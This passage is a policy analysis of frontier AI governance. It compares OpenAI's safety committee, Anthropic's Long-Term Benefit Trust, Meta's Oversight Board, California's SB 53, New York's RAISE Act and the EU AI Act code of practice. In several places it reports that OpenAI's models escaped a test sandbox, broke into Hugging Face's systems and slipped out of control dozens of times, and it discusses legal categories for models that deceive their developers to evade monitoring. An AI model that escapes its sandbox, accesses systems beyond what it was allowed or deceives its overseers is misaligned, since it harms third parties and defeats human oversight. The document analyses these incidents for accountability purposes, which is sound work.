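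Deadlines have worked here too. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to find a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano's appointment met that condition about six weeks early. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), which critics of the restructuring published on its first anniversary, calls this the bare minimum because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on the company's board. The critics also point out that D'Angelo owns shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

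Most of the conditions are harder to check from outside. Whitmer's coalition, Not For Private Gain (2026), assessed 20 of them in September. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed compliance on eight more because it found no sign of a breach. It rated three as potentially violated, including the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources. OpenAI has published neither the contract that gives the committee its approval right nor the 2024 board resolution that defines its authority.

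### What the committee has done with its power

The best evidence of the committee's influence is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and had held up releases many other times with questions or requests for data. He also said nobody at the company had pushed back. As a company witness, he had an obvious reason to describe the committee as effective, but he was testifying in court, and OpenAI's staff could easily have contradicted a false claim. He did not give enough detail to show how disruptive the delays were. A two-day wait for a missing test result would be little evidence of how OpenAI would react to a three-month halt.

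The committee evidently allowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, since it reportedly has the final say on such releases (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added stronger safeguards before the release. Not For Private Gain objects that the company had promised to specify the safeguards for such a model before one existed, but worked them out only when Astra was nearly ready. The committee may have had good reasons to accept this, but the public has not seen them.

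A power over releases also does not prevent harm that a model causes before its release. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during tests. The committee's remit covers model development as well as deployment, so it could have demanded better safeguards for the tests. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs.

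The members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. They depend on employees to tell them what is going wrong. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an October 2026 letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to the committee and two other bodies, warned that employees had become afraid to speak. All three had worked on safety at OpenAI until it dismissed them the week before. They deny leaking to the press and believe their contacts with outside researchers were within the scope of their jobs. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, a committee that hears only from executives will learn about problems late. The committee could reduce that risk by hiring a few investigators who report to Kolter and can question any employee in confidence.

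### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's trust owns a single share, called Class T, which has no financial value but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. In April 2026, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October filing to sell shares to the public, describes the trustees as independent and "financially disinterested".

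Four of the five trustee seats are filled, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. None of them made a career in AI safety, although Christiano, who did, was a trustee until 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Expertise matters less for choosing directors than for judging a model, but the trustees still need enough of it to recognise when the directors are making a serious mistake.

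The Trust has no authority over strategy or daily management (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Its trustees approve the outside reviewers of risk reports and can give advice. They also contribute a closing commentary to the public benefit report that Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year, where they could criticise the company.

As a counterweight, a company owned by the seven founders will receive one Class F share just before the sale, according to the share filing. The share will carry 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes will follow those of the public shareholders. The share lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

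Employees other than the founders will receive Class E shares, which have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters". Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Anthropic's original 2023 design already let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

There is a sensible case for an override. Nobody outside the Trust elects the trustees, so somebody would need to be able to stop them if they made reckless appointments. Employees are also better informed than most investors. But a trust is most useful when the founders and staff want to do something unsafe, and that is when they would be likely to vote together.

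The two companies' directors also have different legal duties. Anthropic's must balance shareholders' profits, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its public purpose. The board of a public benefit corporation decides how to weigh such interests (Claims Journal, 2026). Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over the result, and in a listed company the minimum stake they need to do so is at most $2 million. Anthropic's directors could therefore lawfully treat the revenue lost by withholding a model as a reason to release it, while OpenAI's may not consider such losses when the issue is safety.

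### One disputed release in two companies

Suppose safety staff find a way past a new model's safeguards that produces usable advice on making a biological weapon. Fixing the safeguards would take six weeks. A competitor is launching next week, and the chief executive, who thinks the risk is small, wants to go ahead with the release.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group could recommend waiting, but executives could reject its advice. The committee could then halt the release. If the company went ahead anyway, it would break its contract with the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board could then remove the company's directors, and California's attorney general could go to court. The chief executive's best option would be to persuade the nonprofit's board to narrow the committee's authority or change its members. California would have to receive notice before the board narrowed that authority, but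 the state's agreement does not mention notice for replacing members other than the chair. If the committee instead sided with the chief executive, the attorneys general would have little basis for stopping the release.

At Anthropic, the staff would have to persuade the chief executive or the board. The trustees could not block the release themselves, but they could press the directors they had elected to order a delay, and replace them if they refused. The new directors could then postpone the launch or dismiss the chief executive. That would be a drastic response to a six-week disagreement, and the trustees would have only days to find and brief the new directors. In a dispute over the Trust's own powers, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would have a say in the founders' vote.

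OpenAI has the better arrangement for overseeing a single release, at least on paper. Anthropic's Trust is better protected from conflicts of interest, because its trustees have no financial stake in the company, while most of the people who control OpenAI's nonprofit also run its business. Anthropic could combine the two strengths by letting the Trust delay any release by, say, 60 days. That would be long enough to fix most problems, and the trustees would not have to replace the board to get them fixed.

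OpenAI can fairly argue that the 2023 crisis is a poor guide to how such a dispute would end today. Altman no longer sits on the body that reviews releases, the attorneys general are monitoring the company, and the committee can ask for a delay without trying to remove a popular leader. Employees are much less likely to threaten to resign over a six-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive. Kolter's testimony, though limited, supports this argument.

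But the pressure that defeated the board in 2023 came from outside its legal structure, and none of the changes removes it. Staff and investors can still threaten to leave, and they have far more money at stake than they did then. Employees will not always side with management, however. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. A committee that wanted to halt an important model would need similar support, and could win it more easily if employees knew what it had decided and why.

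### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board, which took its first cases in 2020, has a longer public record than the arrangements at OpenAI or Anthropic. It hears appeals over what people may post on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Its ruling on a particular post binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the board describes a recent case in which Meta restored an anti-scam video by the Taiwanese authorities after the board overturned its removal.

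The board's wider recommendations, such as changes to Meta's rules, do not bind the company. Meta must reply to them publicly, and a committee of the board tracks what it does. By the board's count at the end of 2025, Meta had acted on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable share, but the count treats a clearer label on a page the same as a change that costs Meta money. In January 2025, Meta ended its use of outside fact-checkers in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised the changes as hasty, but it could not reverse them.

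Meta is still the board's only funder, but it pays through an independent trust so that it cannot cut off funds after a ruling it dislikes. Meta also chose many of the first members, though the 21-member board now recruits its own. The founding member believes the funding has not compromised the board's independence but wants a fund that the whole industry would support.

Meta obeys its Oversight Board's binding rulings, but this is only weak evidence that an AI company would accept a costly halt, since restoring one video costs Meta almost nothing. The board's practice of publishing its decisions with reasons, which lets outsiders see when Meta ignores its advice, is easier to copy. After each major launch, OpenAI's committee could similarly publish whether it had asked for a delay, how long the delay lasted and what the company fixed, leaving out details that would help attackers.

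## California's disclosure law and the state laws modelled on it

Since 1 January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required the largest AI developers to publish their safety rules and follow them. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can fine it for breaking them, but the law sets no standard of safety that a model has to meet. SB 53 was the first American law aimed at frontier developers. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

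### Who has to comply

The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay under the limit by training a model in stages. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with combined revenue, including affiliates, above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

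Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause on fines mentions only large developers, so a small one could apparently ignore these duties without paying a fine under SB 53. A company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue so far would also count as small under the revenue test.

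The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. This definition excludes a chatbot that encourages one user after another to harm themselves, however many people it hurts. At least eight states are suing OpenAI over harms of that kind under other laws, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

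### What companies must publish

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what the company does when a model reaches them, how it protects model weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

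A frontier developer must also publish a report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outsiders took part. A system card that contains the required information is enough.

This deadline would have helped with Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google called that release experimental, but under SB 53 that would excuse a late report only if Google had shared the model mainly for others to develop or evaluate.

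Companies may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. For large developers, this ban also covers statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement that was reasonable and made in good faith is exempt.

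### What only the state sees

A developer must also report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office.

Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule. They can cover models that have no system card yet because the company has not released them. However, the company writes the summaries itself, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the full assessments.

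Both kinds of report are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, without naming the companies. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports, if any, companies filed in the law's first year.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report probably contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. An employee who wins can recover legal fees.

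SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across a hidden test result while working on something else would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or outside researchers.

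Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. This could be one of the few ways for OpenAI's safety committee to hear bad news that executives have not filtered, though a quarterly report could still arrive long after a release.

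### Liability for a company's own words

Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to follow its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing documents, false statements and unreported incidents. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the law does not let the state delay a release.

Having companies write their own safety rules is a clever way to regulate a technology that changes quickly. The legislature did not have to choose tests that might soon be obsolete, and companies could not easily complain that their own rules were unworkable.

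The law also gives companies a reason to make vague commitments. Suppose two companies each release a model without having an outside laboratory test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The first company's framework promised such a test for every new model, so the company has broken the law and can be fined. The second promised to "consult external experts where appropriate" and can reply that it did not think a consultation appropriate this time, so it cannot be fined even though it took the same risk.

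Anthropic's late tests in 2024 would probably violate the law today, though the fine would presumably be small. The company then gave itself more time, which would be legal today as long as it published a reason.

Legislators knew they were leaving the content of the plans to the companies. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans", and in a later analysis it called the approach "very light-touch".

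Companies do have some reasons to be specific. They cannot skip any of the ten subjects, and journalists, customers and rival companies can compare the published frameworks. A company that sells in Europe may also have to be more exact there. These pressures seem weaker than a lawyer's advice to avoid creating liability. A legislature could change that advice by requiring every framework to name at least one test, one threshold and one consequence for each catastrophic risk, so that a vague framework would also violate the law.

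The $1 million penalty is small, at 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Its size matters less if publicity is the main reason companies comply.

### The Midas Project's complaints

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 in February 2026. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI model for writing software. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* that this was its first launch of a model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level but could not rule it out.

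According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune also reports that the company said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it believed the model lacked.

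OpenAI may have intended its reading all along, but it wrote the rule, admitted that the rule was unclear, and explained it in a document accompanying the disputed release. In contract cases, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the party that drafted it. SB 53 has no such rule, though it instructs courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. If courts accept a company's later explanation of its own wording, companies will have more incentive to write vaguely.

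A second complaint, in September, depends less on interpretation. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to meet the law's requirements. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model and give it a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

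OpenAI told Fortune it was "confident" it had complied. It said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices met specific regulatory requirements. OpenAI published assessments of these models under the Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that they do not cover loss of control.

The complaint looks strong on that category. If OpenAI never assigned the tiers, it apparently did not follow its framework. If it assigned them privately, it still had to publish a summary of the results with each model, at least for the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers. OpenAI could argue that other parts of its system cards were an adequate summary, but no tier appears in them. If a court treated each release as a single violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

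The framework made this complaint possible. Before SB 53, OpenAI did not have to publish a document that an outsider could compare with its system cards, and it could have replied that any omission was its own business. But the Midas Project cannot sue for the penalty. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires should help his office judge such disputes.

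California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after its models had broken into another company's systems. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, which allow remedies that SB 53 does not mention. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

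Some of Bonta's allegations resemble a case under SB 53, including that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and did not follow its own internal policies. The unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could also violate that law.

### Why the July break-in did not have to be reported

The systems that OpenAI's models entered in July 2026 belonged to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the break-in publicly, but SB 53 probably did not require it to tell the state. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

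| Incident under SB 53 | The July break-in |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | No reported injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true | An unsupervised cyberattack is the right kind of event, but the known harm was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injuries |
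| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | Debatable |

The law's exclusion for evaluations appears only in the fourth category and applies to tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so the state could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI, which is different from exploiting a flaw in its software, and that the episode revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

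The state disagreed, saying the break-in fell below the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definition has an even odder consequence for stolen models. If a foreign government copied the weights of even the most dangerous model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category until somebody was hurt, and by then the state could do little about it. The chapter on whistleblowers has its own definition of an incident, which also counts unauthorised access that causes property damage or loss, so the law could protect an employee who reported a theft that the company did not have to report.

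A reporting law is most useful when it collects near misses, because they are more common than disasters and authorities can act on them in time. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. Bonta says the company has refused to give details of all the incidents it knows about, even after subpoenas.

SB 1047 would probably have covered the break-in. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if either demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be injured first, and the developer would have had 72 hours to report the incident. Wiener told KQED in July that SB 53 was still strong but that his work was not done. Pho reports that by September he was saying Newsom should have accepted the original draft.

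### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on each new model; report incidents | Largely the same |
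| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

New York's shorter deadline is an improvement. Its new office, which will assess large developers and publish an annual report, has a clearer job than an emergency agency for which AI is a minor part of its work.

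Illinois has since enacted Senate Bill 315. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, groups it with the other two as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Lawmakers in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed bills with a similar focus, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

A company that operates nationally will probably write one framework to satisfy all of these states. It will then make sense to meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere, so New York's 72 hours could become the standard in practice, even for incidents that California gives companies 15 days to report.

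### Evaluators assigned by the state

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December 2026 that would make SB 53 much stronger. Under AB 1, or the ASSURE Act, the state would assign independent evaluators to work inside the large developers. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) lists the main changes:

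- The definition of an incident would cover the kind of loss of control that occurred in the summer of 2026.
- Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.
- They would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it.
- The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.
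- Whistleblowers would have stronger protection.

Spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development would replace revenue as the test for a large developer, so a rich start-up with no product could no longer escape the heavier duties. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *RTFB* that the computing threshold would also fall to 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the present figure.

The evaluators would probably make the most difference of these changes. A 24-hour deadline cannot help if a company does not know anything has happened, and OpenAI has said it learned of its models' attack from Hugging Face. Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed warning signs for weeks. An evaluator who could read the monitoring records might have noticed the signs, and would have had less reason than OpenAI's staff to hope they meant nothing.

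Having the state assign examiners also addresses the main weakness of the White House accord, because a company could not replace a strict examiner with a lenient one. The reform that made Gujarat's auditors more truthful likewise stopped factories from choosing their own auditors.

The plan has risks too. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and AI companies can pay them more than most public programmes can. Evaluators with access to unreleased models would give spies another target. They might also grow too close to the company's staff unless the state rotated them. None of these problems seems serious enough to justify leaving the companies unobserved, but because experts are scarce, the first evaluators could do less than the bill's supporters hope.

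Bonta's department formally co-sponsors AB 1 and the Assembly's speaker is a co-author, according to Mowshowitz, who strongly endorses the bill if its technical faults are fixed. Some OpenAI employees have supported it personally. It still has to pass both houses, and because Newsom's term ends in January 2027, his successor will decide whether to sign it. A more aggressive bill, SB 27, would let the state limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and how fast they advance.

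### Trust but verify

Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026) defend the approach behind SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argue that a government that regulates AI too early may lock in bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence needed to write better rules. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the supporting evidence. Government bodies then verify what the companies say.

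The report calls for a stronger system of evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents, so it does not treat California's work as complete. One author has since moved to Anthropic and another to the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group is now at OpenAI. These moves do not discredit the report's argument, but they show how few independent experts there are.

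Critics think SB 53 relies heavily on trusting companies and does very little to verify what they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law "provides no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement dependent on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) measures the law against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and finds only partial or vague alignment. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the law's weakness to technology industry lobbying.

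The law's first year supports the critics' point about verification. A nonprofit found the missing risk tiers by reading public documents, and Hugging Face caught the July intrusion. SB 53 gave no official the right to examine a model or its test records. But the year also supports the Carnegie report's claim that disclosure helps lawmakers write better rules. The intrusion exposed the gap in the law's definition of an incident, and Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill to close it less than five months after OpenAI's announcement. However, her evidence came mostly from what companies had chosen to disclose, and she argues that public accountability cannot depend on their willingness to disclose it.

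### State laws or one federal rule

Other critics object to any state regulating frontier AI. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue that Congress should govern the national market while states police harmful uses within their borders. The Constitution limits how far a state can burden commerce elsewhere, and they think bills like those in California and New York risk exceeding that limit because their costs far outweigh their local benefits. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, warned Congress that a patchwork of state laws would hold the United States back in its race with China.

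The constitutional argument faces a difficult precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight confinement, although nearly all the farms that had to change were in other states. SB 53 arguably interferes less with business in other states, since it mostly makes companies publish and follow their own rules. New York copied much of California's law, which weakens the worry about a patchwork of conflicting state rules. A single national rule would still be simpler and would protect people in the many states that have no such law.

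Congress has not passed a law blocking state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade judges that a particular law is invalid. SB 53 was still in force a year later, when Bauer-Kahan introduced her bill to revise it.

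SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, SB 53 would automatically stop applying to the subjects that act covers. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, which could matter for models built for the military. The Office of Emergency Services can already let companies follow federal incident rules instead of California's if the federal rules are at least as strict.

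The effect of pre-emption on safety depends on what replaces the state laws. The FRONTIER Act would add annual audits, licensed verifiers and a power to suspend dangerous models, none of which SB 53 has, so replacing SB 53 with it could make people safer. The case for replacing it would be weaker if AB 1 had already become law, because Californians would lose evaluators assigned by the state and get verifiers that the companies choose. A moratorium on state laws with no federal replacement would remove the companies' duty to follow their published frameworks.

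## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on AI companies directly, whereas SB 53 makes them follow safety rules that they write themselves. Independent experts drafted a voluntary code of practice that describes in detail how a company can meet the Act's duties. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office.

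### How a voluntary code gets legal force

The heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could spread widely. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties of companies that provide these models: to evaluate each model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents without undue delay; and to keep the model and its hardware secure.

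These duties are compulsory but broad. The Act does not specify how long a test should last or what a report should contain, but the code does. A company may rely on the code to show that it meets its duties. A company that does not sign the code must convince the Commission that it meets them in some other adequate way. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

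Following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, according to the code's own text. Only European technical standards will give companies a legal presumption that they comply, though companies can rely on the code to show compliance until such a standard exists. Breaking the code carries no penalty of its own, but a signatory that ignored it would have to prove some other way that it had met its duties under the Act, and the AI Office would probably already be asking questions.

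### Who signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list.

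The number of signatures is a little misleading, because the safety chapter matters only to companies with the most advanced models. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafters state that they assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed the code but is unlikely to be one of them. Meta could well be, and the AI Office will have no common template for judging whatever alternative to the code Meta offers.

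### The framework and the model report

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to write a safety framework and send the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company must define measurable tiers of capability, describe the safeguards required at each tier, and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far. It may develop, sell or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a margin for error. At least once a year, it must review the framework and record any failures to follow it.

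The code also requires the framework to be "state-of-the-art". This makes vague promises riskier than they are under SB 53, because a company whose framework was much vaguer than its competitors' would have trouble calling it state of the art. However, the company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and many of the requirements are only for "appropriate" measures.

The company must then write a model report and give it to the AI Office by the day the model goes on the EU market. The report goes well beyond a typical system card. It must include:

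- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, and the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold
- all test results relevant to those risks, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test
- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- an outline of how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months

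The requirement to provide random examples is useful because a low score on a hacking test can have several causes. The model may be unable to hack, it may have refused to try, or the testing software may have crashed. Readers who see the model's actual answers have a chance of telling these apart, and random selection prevents the company from picking only the flattering ones.

The rules on timing are weaker. The AI Office does not approve models, so a company can launch on the same day it delivers the report. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version with its main argument. Millions of people could therefore use a model for three weeks before any official sees the full test results.

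### Outside evaluators and when companies may skip them

Companies must also have qualified outside evaluators test each model. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and they should get enough time. The code gives 20 business days as an example that suits most tests. Where appropriate, they should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and access to its written reasoning. The company attaches any available evaluator reports to its own report, and the evaluators keep control over publication. These terms are much better than the White House accord's, although the company still chooses the evaluator.

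A company may skip outside evaluation in two situations. The first is when the new model is at least as safe as an older "reference" model. The new model must create no materially different danger and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. A minor update might pass this test, but a new frontier model should not. The second is when the company has searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no qualified evaluator. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

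The second exemption is more worrying because qualified evaluators are scarce. A company that wanted to avoid them could offer unattractive terms, wait 20 business days and report that nobody suitable had applied. It would have to justify the omission in its model report, but by then the model could be on sale.

### Reporting serious incidents

The code's deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm and runs from when the company learns that its model was involved.

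| Harm that the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

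Under the code, companies report cyberattacks and stolen weights even if nobody is injured, so it covers the kind of break-in that fell outside SB 53. The Act itself is less clear, because its definition of a serious incident mentions death, damage to health or property, and disrupted infrastructure, but not cyberattacks as such. This is one place where the code appears to go beyond what the Act requires.

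### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's formal powers, which the AI Office uses on its behalf, took effect a year after the duties did. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on sale before August 2025 into compliance.

| Power | How it works |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | The Commission can fine a company for refusing or for giving misleading answers |
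| Evaluate a model | The Office can test it or appoint independent experts, with access that can extend to source code, if documents are not enough or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Order measures | The Commission can require safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine | Up to 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher |

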